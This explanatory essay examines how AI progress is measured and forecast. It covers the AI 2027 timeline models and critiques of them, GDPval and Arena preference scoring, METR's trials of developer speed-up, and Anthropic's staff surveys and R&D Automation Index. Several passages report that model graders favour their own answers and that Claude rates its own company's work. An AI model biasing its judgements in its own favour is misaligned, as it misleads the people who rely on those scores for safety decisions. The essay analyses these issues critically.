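In a reply under the post, Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid him $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model properly and that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. A newer version of the model already treated the 10% as uncertain. They defended the rest by arguing that no one can forecast AGI from well-tested trends alone, because there is no data yet on important factors. They also thought doublings probably do get easier at long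 horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They said that even without this effect, their model gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

They called their model the "least bad" one available and argued that publishing it let people like titotal criticise it. That is a good reason to publish the model, since he could not have critiqued it line by line if they had only announced a date. It is a weaker reason to trust the output, because the least bad model can still be uninformative. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That may be a fair objection to his criticism of the curves, but the fixed 10% would be a problem even if the curve matched past data perfectly.

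Lifland wrote that he had tried not to choose inputs to suit the answer he expected, but "of course probably implicitly did to some extent". In December 2025, the project replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. This change in the date was at least twice as large as the shift the following April.

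### Doubt that the interval leaves out

A simulation of this kind draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates a date, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 80% of the dates becomes the published range. Even a wide range can leave out much of the forecasters' uncertainty, because it reflects only the uncertainty they entered.

A forecaster using the simple formula with a 12-hour horizon might be 80% sure that the doubling time is between 3 and 5.3 months, and fix the requirement at one year. Her simulation then gives an 80% range of 22 to 39 months. In conversation, she admits that the requirement could be as short as six weeks or as long as eight years. If she enters that as another 80% range, with a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale for both inputs, the result widens to roughly 16 to 47 months. Her published range is now almost twice as wide, although she has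 learned nothing new about AI.

Such disagreement about the requirement is realistic. In the original *AI 2027* model, Lifland's central value was 10 years and another forecaster's was 1.5 months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that difference alone moves the predicted date by 25 months.

A forecaster who enters a range for every input still has to choose the curve, and the ranges are judgements too. Running the simulation a million times instead of a thousand makes the result smoother but doesn't test the ranges or the choice of curve.

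A sensitivity table shows readers which inputs most affect the date, so they can replace the ones they disagree with. In the table above, raising the requirement from one year to three adds six months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 11 months if it doubles every seven. A list that changed one input at a time would not show this interaction. But the table doesn't show which row is right, and it covers only the inputs its maker thought to vary.

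Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI forecasting models, publish sensitivity analyses, and compare predictions with outcomes, as climate modellers and economic forecasters do. The AI Futures Project already does part of this by letting visitors to its website enter their own values and see how the dates change.

### New inputs in August 2026

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Even the current horizon in the formula is becoming uncertain for the strongest models.

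In August, the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to calculate the date, one based on an AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They give uplift the most weight.

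The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives a date of about May 2028.

As Lifland and colleagues argue, the required uplift is easier to estimate than the required horizon. Today's uplift, however, is harder to establish than today's horizon: Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 puts the automated coder 44 months away, and starting from 4 puts it 13 months away. His doubling time also depends partly on other people's judgements. The staff surveys suggested about 3.5 months after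 a correction, but he lengthened this to five, partly out of deference to two researchers whose "subjective sense" was that it was longer.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. He says that he guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. But he chose the inputs for all three with the same overall view of AI progress, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be. The update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his.

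Their final forecasts also include adjustments made outside the model. The model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he found overconfident and lowered to 60%. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model. He did the same with the *AI 2027* model, preferring 2030 to its output of December 2028, and now thinks he was right to. In what appears to be his reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, he calls the biggest difference between his and Kokotajlo's views outside the model's explicit inputs "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far progress in coding agents will go.

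The August update reports slightly earlier dates overall, and as of 24 November 2026 the AI Futures Project had not published another. It also specifies that the dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Earlier documentation had implied that the forecasters allowed for such delays, but some of them had assumed there would be none. The April and August median years for the automated coder may therefore rest on different assumptions.

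## Preference ratings as scores: GDPval and Arena

Each attempt at a METR task counts as a pass or a fail, but much professional work, such as a legal memo, has no answer key. Preference ratings rely on judges' choices instead. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with another professional's. The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects votes from the public. Both published scores depend on who the judges are, what they see and how their choices are counted.

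### GDPval, step by step

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, the paper selected about five occupations with the highest total wages among those that are mostly digital. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if OpenAI's model GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, as digital.

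Professionals in these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Applicants had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten got to contribute. The main results use a published subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Each task has a request, the work a professional produced in response, and often some reference files. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives an example on its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page. A technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan for five musicians, showing their microphones and monitors, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

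Other professionals from the same occupation grade the work. They see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then rank the pieces. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 gradings per model. Graders rated 47.6% of the work by the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's.

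The comparison was only partly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The models also had different tools. Claude ran in its ordinary user interface so that it could use a new file-creation feature, while the OpenAI models had web search and a code interpreter.

### Counting a tie

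The 47.6% includes ties. Two invented models show how much this can matter.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 30% | 40% |
| Ties | 18% | 4% |
| Losses | 52% | 56% |
| **Wins or ties** | 48% | 44% |
| **Wins plus half the ties** | 39% | 42% |

Model A scores 48% if a tie counts as a win and 39% if it counts as half a win. With the same grader verdicts, it ranks ahead of model B under the first rule and behind it under the second.

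Under "wins or ties", parity is above 50% when some comparisons are tied. Two equally good professionals who tie in 18% of comparisons would each win 41%, so each would score 59%. It would be a mistake to read model A's 48% as almost level with the professional, who won 52% of the comparisons outright while the model won only 30%. Patwardhan and colleagues may have made a similar mistake when they write, right after reporting Claude's 47.6%, that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks". Just over half is the share that the professionals won outright against Claude.

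The "wins or ties" rate measures how often the model's work is no worse than the professional's. That is useful to an employer who can get the model's work far more cheaply and may not need it to be better. But a reader who wants to know which is better needs wins, ties and losses reported separately.

### When graders disagree

Patwardhan and colleagues also measured inter-rater agreement. Two identical verdicts on a piece of work counted as full agreement, a tie and a win as half, and opposite verdicts as none. Average agreement was 70.8%.

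Some agreement would arise by chance. Suppose two graders of model A ignore the work and pick verdicts at random, with 30% wins, 18% ties and 52% losses. They would give opposite verdicts 31% of the time, and only one of them would choose a tie 30% of the time. If a single tie counts as half agreement, their agreement would be 54%. On that assumption, the professionals' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

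Graders agree more often by chance when a model is weak, because it nearly always loses. If a model has 10% wins, 5% ties and 85% losses, graders who picked verdicts at random in those proportions would show 78% agreement. This partly explains why GDPval's graders agreed most about the least capable models.

Disagreement that comes from random differences in taste mostly cancels out over 1,980 gradings. If all the gradings were independent, a score of 48% would have a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the nine gradings of each task share the same request and human work. If each task counts as only one observation, the standard error is 3.4 points. The true standard error is somewhere between the two. A taste that all graders share, such as a preference for neat slides, doesn't cancel out however many people grade.

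This makes small differences hard to interpret. heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* gives OpenAI's GDPval figures from April 2026: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If OpenAI still used 220 tasks and nine gradings of each, and the errors for its two models were independent, the 1.9-point gap between them would have a standard error of 1.2 to 3.5 points, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better. The long-term rise is far too large to be noise, since GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

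Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5% below the humans' agreement with one another. If chance agreement is 54%, the automatic grader was 12 points above chance and the humans were 17 points above, so the grader achieved about 70% of the humans' above-chance agreement. The 65.7% excludes 12 tasks that the grader couldn't handle reliably. The grader agreed less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

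### From votes to ratings

In GDPval, every model faces the same opponent, so the share of wins and ties is enough to rank the models. In Arena, models mostly face one another. A visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names after the vote. A model that wins 60% of its votes against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones, so the ranking has to adjust for the strength of each model's opponents.

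Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, the method originally served to rank sports teams, and in Arena each language model is a player. Every model has a rating *R*, and the chance that voters prefer A to B is

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

Software calculates the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. By a convention from the Elo system in chess, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If model A is 100 points ahead of model B, voters should prefer A about 64% of the time, because 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is about 0.64. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 10 points gives 51.4%.

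The formula can also predict the result of a match that never took place. If A is 100 points ahead of B and B is 100 ahead of C, voters should prefer A to C 76% of the time. This assumes we can rate all models on a single scale. If voters preferred A to B for its code, B to C for its prose and C to A for its brevity, no set of ratings could reproduce their votes.

Only the difference between two ratings appears in the formula. Adding 500 points to every model's rating changes none of the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero, and a model rated 1500 isn't 50% better than one rated 1000. The operator has to choose a reference point. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site at the time, used an early version of GPT-4 as the anchor in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024).

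The gaps also depend on how careful the judges are. Suppose careful judges would prefer model A to model B 90% of the time, which is a lead of 382 points. If a fifth of the voters click the wrong button, A gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74% of the votes, and its lead shrinks by more than half, to 182 points, even though the models are the same.

By June 2026, Arena had collected over 6.8 million votes on more than 360 models, according to Local AI Master, an unofficial guide to the site. The guide put the top group within about 55 points of one another. With a 55-point gap, voters would prefer the lower-rated model 42% of the time.

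### Whose votes, and on which prompts

Anyone can open the Arena site and vote, and most voters are not selected experts. Reiter, a researcher who writes about evaluation, calls them "random people" (2025). Their one advantage over GDPval's graders is that they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. But someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together usually doesn't know the answer, and so can't easily tell whether the more convincing reply is correct.

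The ranking changes with the prompts. LMSYS found in May 2024 that Meta's small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct did about as well as the early GPT-4 on English prompts overall, but much worse on difficult ones. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick and colleagues trained a system to predict a separate ranking for each prompt, then used it to send each prompt to the model that voters would probably like best. The combined system reached first place on Arena in January 2025, which would hardly be possible if one model were best at everything.

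Arena also has an expert ranking, Arena Expert, which LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes as counting only the hardest prompts from expert users. The site has rankings for particular occupations too. These rankings are closer to GDPval because the person who writes the prompt also casts the vote. However, Arena defines them by the prompts, whereas OpenAI interviewed and tested its experts. A hard question about tax law is fairly good evidence that its author knows tax law, but weaker evidence than 14 years of practice.

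Voters can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that period. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share went from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

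Chen and colleagues tracked individual voters approximately, using an identifier based on their network address. The same voters became harsher about the same pairs, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. The most likely explanation is that people got used to better models.

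The rankings were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner didn't change, while "both are bad" votes continued to rise. People expected more of an acceptable answer, but still agreed as often about which answer was better. This is a reason to prefer comparisons to ratings of whether an answer is acceptable. Mertens and colleagues had workers judge whether AI output met a minimum standard, and if workers' standards rise in the same way, such scores collected a year apart will understate progress. GDPval is partly protected from this because graders always compare the model's work with the same professional's work.

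First place in the ranking can be unstable even when comparisons are stable on average. Chen and colleagues cite research in which removing a handful of votes changed which model came first.

### Length and style

Voters may prefer an answer for its length, friendliness or formatting as well as its correctness. Suppose they prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 rating points, and A's answers are usually longer. If A's share falls to 50% when the answers are equally long, its whole lead came from length. Analysts can estimate such effects by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length, headings, lists and bold type.

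Arena offers such a correction, called *style control*, and LMArena applied it in its analysis of expert prompts. In April 2025, Arena added a version for emotional tone after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive than older ones. However, a correction for length also takes away part of the credit from answers that are longer because they cover something the others missed.

Developers can also tune models to suit voters. That same month, Arena said that Meta's entry, a version of Llama 4 Maverick, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also announced a change to its policies in the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces.

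Presentation had a large effect in GDPval as well. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also included instructions to check the work for correctness, so some of the gain may have come from better content, but most of the instructions were about layout. The black squares did make the files worse, but the higher win rate is not evidence that the model's professional knowledge improved.

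### Private tests before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured large developers. It found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one that did best. In the month before it released Llama 4, Meta privately tested as many as 27 models.

Choosing the highest-rated of many versions exaggerates its score even if all the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly six points, because chance affects who votes and on what. The highest-rated of 50 equally good versions will on average be about 2.2 standard errors too high, or 14 points. With 27 versions and only 1,000 votes each, the excess is about 22 points. These rough figures ignore ties, but 22 points could change a rank near the top by several places.

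Arena replied that the effect is smaller, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. It said the claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Cohere's research lab was among the institutions behind the paper, as Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

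Arena also agreed to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes.

Arena's figure for the size of the luck effect looks about right, and fresh votes do remove that effect. But private testing also lets a company with 27 different versions find out which one Arena's voters like most, and that version will keep its lead however many of them vote. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models. That's true if "best" means most popular with Arena's voters, but one of the other 26 versions may be better for a buyer who needs accurate contracts.

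Singh and colleagues also criticised how the site retires models. A model withdrawn in 2024 was never compared directly with the models of 2026. Its ranking relative to them depends on chains of comparisons through other models, made while the prompts were changing, and the Bradley–Terry model has no term for such changes.

### Correct, useful or polished

Anyone could check whether the band's stage plan gives the drummer a monitor at about ten o'clock, and whether each singer's microphone feeds both an earpiece and the main sound desk. Whether a stagehand could read the plan in a dark hall is a matter of judgement. A grader who picks one plan over another combines all of this in a single choice, and the score doesn't show how much each consideration counted.

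GDPval comes close to showing that the model graders prefer need not be the most accurate one. Claude Opus 4.1 was rated best overall and did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 did so on accuracy, including correct calculations and following instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives the results by file type. Claude won 48% of comparisons for slides and 46% for PDFs, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. The tasks also differ between file types, so format may not explain the whole gap. Nobody checked the work against an independent standard, and Patwardhan and colleagues took the reasons for wins and losses from the graders' written explanations.

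A cleaner test would have one group of experts choose the better answer and another check every claim in both. Without such a test, we don't know how often professionals choose the less accurate work. Some evidence suggests that they notice mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* refers to preference studies by Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Harvey's experts named invented content as a main factor in choosing between two otherwise thorough answers.

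A win rate counts all losses equally, whether the model's work was catastrophic or acceptable but weaker than the professional's. When other experts looked again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its work as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic. In another 23% of cases, they thought the model's work was better than the professional's. The largest group, which must be nearly half, was acceptable but weaker.

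Supporters of preference ratings can fairly reply that using only questions with an answer key would leave out much of what professionals are paid for. Preference ratings also have no ceiling, because once models regularly beat the professional, evaluators can compare them with a stronger model instead. The argument about answer keys is much weaker for ratings of how much AI speeds up work, because someone could time the work.

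### When models do the grading

Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, its own version of OpenAI's 220 tasks, with language models as judges. In version 2.1, one of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) judges each comparison, choosing which of two anonymous submissions responds better to the task. The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, with a tie counting as half a win for each side.

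There are now two kinds of GDPval score, and a tracker that labels both "GDPval" will confuse its readers. For OpenAI's original percentage, professionals compare a model's work with a professional's, and a tie counts as a win for the model. The GDPval-AA rating compares models with one another, using models as judges, and counts a tie as half a win.

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led GDPval-AA with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The confidence intervals extend about 26 points either way. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means that the judges would prefer Claude 51.3% of the time, so we can infer almost nothing from the order of these three. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons, not whether human experts would agree with the judges. Using several judges from different companies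 makes it less likely that one model's bias toward its own style determines the ranking, but the judges may still share a bias that professionals don't have.

The anchor has changed too. Version 2.1 sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version set the work of human experts at about 1000. I don't have much confidence in that source, but if it is right, a chart that joins the two versions could show a jump on the day of the switch even if no model had changed.

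GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks checked by software but worse on tasks rated by preference. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, which means the judges would choose Astra's work over GPT-5.6 Sol's about 44% of the time. On AutomationBench-AA, where software checks whether the model has completed an office workflow, Astra scored 69% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60%. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so these results don't prove that the judges preferred worse work. Astra also took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and may have produced less thorough documents.

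GDPval-AA no longer counts towards Artificial Analysis' main index. The index now includes AA-Briefcase, a test built on office projects that last several weeks. Its judges compare the quality of analysis and presentation separately, and also check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail requirements. The headline rating combines all three, but readers can look up whether a model leads because of its analysis or its presentation.

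## Believed and measured speed-up from AI tools

In a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, METR timed experienced programmers working with and without AI, and asked them how much AI had changed their speed. The programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by a fifth, but their tasks took about a fifth longer when they used it.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer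 could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The trial's outcome is the percentage change in time,

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so −50% means that AI halves the time and +100% means that it doubles it. Becker and colleagues also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result, paying them up to $50 or $100 depending on how close they came.

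| | Change in time | A 100-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but even the lower end is 22 percentage points from the developers' estimate.

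The 19% also depends partly on the developers' judgement. The raw difference between the two groups of tasks was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts of how long they would take without AI. The analysts used those forecasts to correct for this. Although the developers were wrong about whether AI would make tasks longer or shorter, they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

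Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. They investigated 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output (developers accepted less than 44% of it), and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The same tools might have saved a lot of time for someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, because several of these causes wouldn't apply. The evidence was unclear for ten other causes, including the possibility that heavy AI users were less likely to take part, and counted against the remaining six, such as unfamiliarity with the editor. Becker and colleagues also thought better models might soon speed up even these developers.

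### Why people misjudge their own speed

The measured times were the ones that the developers themselves had reported after each task. They had recorded a slowdown without noticing it.

A difference of 19% would have been hard to notice, because each developer did only about 15 tasks on average, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who says that AI saved 20% is comparing the time a task took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI.

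To judge how much time AI saved them, people have to imagine how long the work would have taken without it, and their expectations may shape that guess. The developers forecast a time saving of 24%, and after dozens of hours of work they had revised that estimate by only four points.

Developers may also confuse effort with time. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and two hours of easy work may feel shorter than an hour and a half of hard work. More code also looks like more progress. Developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, although the tasks were the ones they had described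 beforehand.

Part of the slowdown may have occurred because developers misjudged how the AI affected their speed. They were free not to use it, so a developer who could always tell when it was slowing them down would have lost little time to it, unless they preferred working with AI because it was easier or felt that the experiment called for using it.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that task time with AI tools changed by −18% for the ten returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%).

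Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. But if we treat the two trials as independent, the returning developers' change from +19% to −18% is about two and a half times its standard error, which suggests a real improvement since early 2025.

METR nevertheless considers the new data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without it. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

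Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks. AI would save 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, or 25% overall. If she withholds half of the second group, the researchers see 85 tasks with an average saving of 19%. The estimate falls further if the developers who benefit most don't take part. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound for these developers. But its evidence for what the trial missed comes largely from interviews and surveys of developers, and the first trial gave reason to distrust such self-reports. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A developer may avoid working without AI because it's slower or just because it's unpleasant.

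Newer tools also made the timing less reliable. Some developers set an AI agent to work on one task and did something else while they waited, so it was unclear how much time to count toward each task.

METR is considering several changes to the design, each with a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay could persuade more people to accept random assignment, but would be more expensive. Researchers could give everyone the same fixed task, which would stop developers from holding back tasks that suit AI, but the work would be less realistic than tasks they chose themselves. Or they could assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. That would also remove much of the selection of tasks, but even fewer people would agree to give up AI entirely, and the comparison would be less precise.

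### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Questions about the value of their work produced lower medians, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording.

Both answers can be honest. A programmer who works 40 hours a week might spend 30 of them on her usual work, which AI doesn't speed up, and the other ten using AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so she is 3.25 times as fast. But without AI she would never have built the charts and dashboards, and to her team they are worth only as much as 20 hours of her usual work. By that measure she has produced 50 hours of value in a 40-hour week, or 1.25 times what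 she would have produced without AI.

For AI research, METR considers value closer to what matters, how much more an employee contributes to progress with AI, but value is also harder to estimate. METR asked people how many months they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, and separately what fraction of that value they could have produced in one month without it. The two answers should have been close to reciprocals, but often weren't.

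Looking back, respondents estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, which corresponds to doing the same work in 23% less time. Developers in the first trial had forecast almost exactly the same saving at about that date, but they turned out to be slower with AI tools. The trial doesn't refute the survey's estimate, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time, but it shows that agreement between two sets of self-reports is weak evidence that either is accurate.

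Seven people claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff are better calibrated, rather than that they overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may be unusual in other ways too.

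### Sixteen answers behind a safety decision

AI companies also have to estimate how much AI tools speed up their own researchers, and the answer affects which safety measures they take. If AI greatly speeds up the development of AI, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. No published trial has timed researchers inside these companies, so they have relied partly on staff surveys.

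Survey samples have often been small. METR notes that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which describe each model's capabilities and risks, reported surveys of fewer than 20 people. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 staff on Slack. According to gentic.news, the median respondent estimated their output at about four times its usual level.

Anthropic based its conclusion about automated research mainly on the answers of the 16 respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as somebody who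 thought it was zero, so even if all 16 chose it, that would be a poor basis for concluding that the risk is very low.

Respondents also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in ASL-4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stricter safeguards. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this may have anchored people towards understating what the model could do.

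Five of the 16 nevertheless gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question again, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

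METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But even a friendly follow-up biases the result if only people with worrying answers get one. Suppose four people misread the question, and two answer too high and two too low. After a follow-up with the two who answered too high, they correct their answers, but the two low answers stay wrong.

The initial result was also imprecise because it came from only 16 people. If they were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, five such answers would be compatible with about 11% to 59% of all the company's researchers thinking the same.

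METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The newsletter writer thezvi similarly thought, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Anthropic had been right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that its process for such decisions was "breaking down" and might give the wrong answer for a later model.

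### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure doesn't come from asking staff. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI and explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

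*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement.

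This avoids some problems of the staff surveys, because the sample is large and nobody has to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI. But the levels are still ratings, and Claude is rating its own company's product. It may also have systematic biases, as model graders on benchmarks do, and 15,000 tasks won't average them out. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a few hundred of the tasks from the same records and publishing how often they agreed with Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

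The cut-off between levels can also exaggerate a change. Suppose that in February people give Claude four instructions on each of 26 tasks out of 100, and the rater calls this close direction. By August they give two, and the rater calls it supervision. The share of tasks that Claude leads rises from 0% to 26%, although people give only two fewer instructions on each of those tasks.

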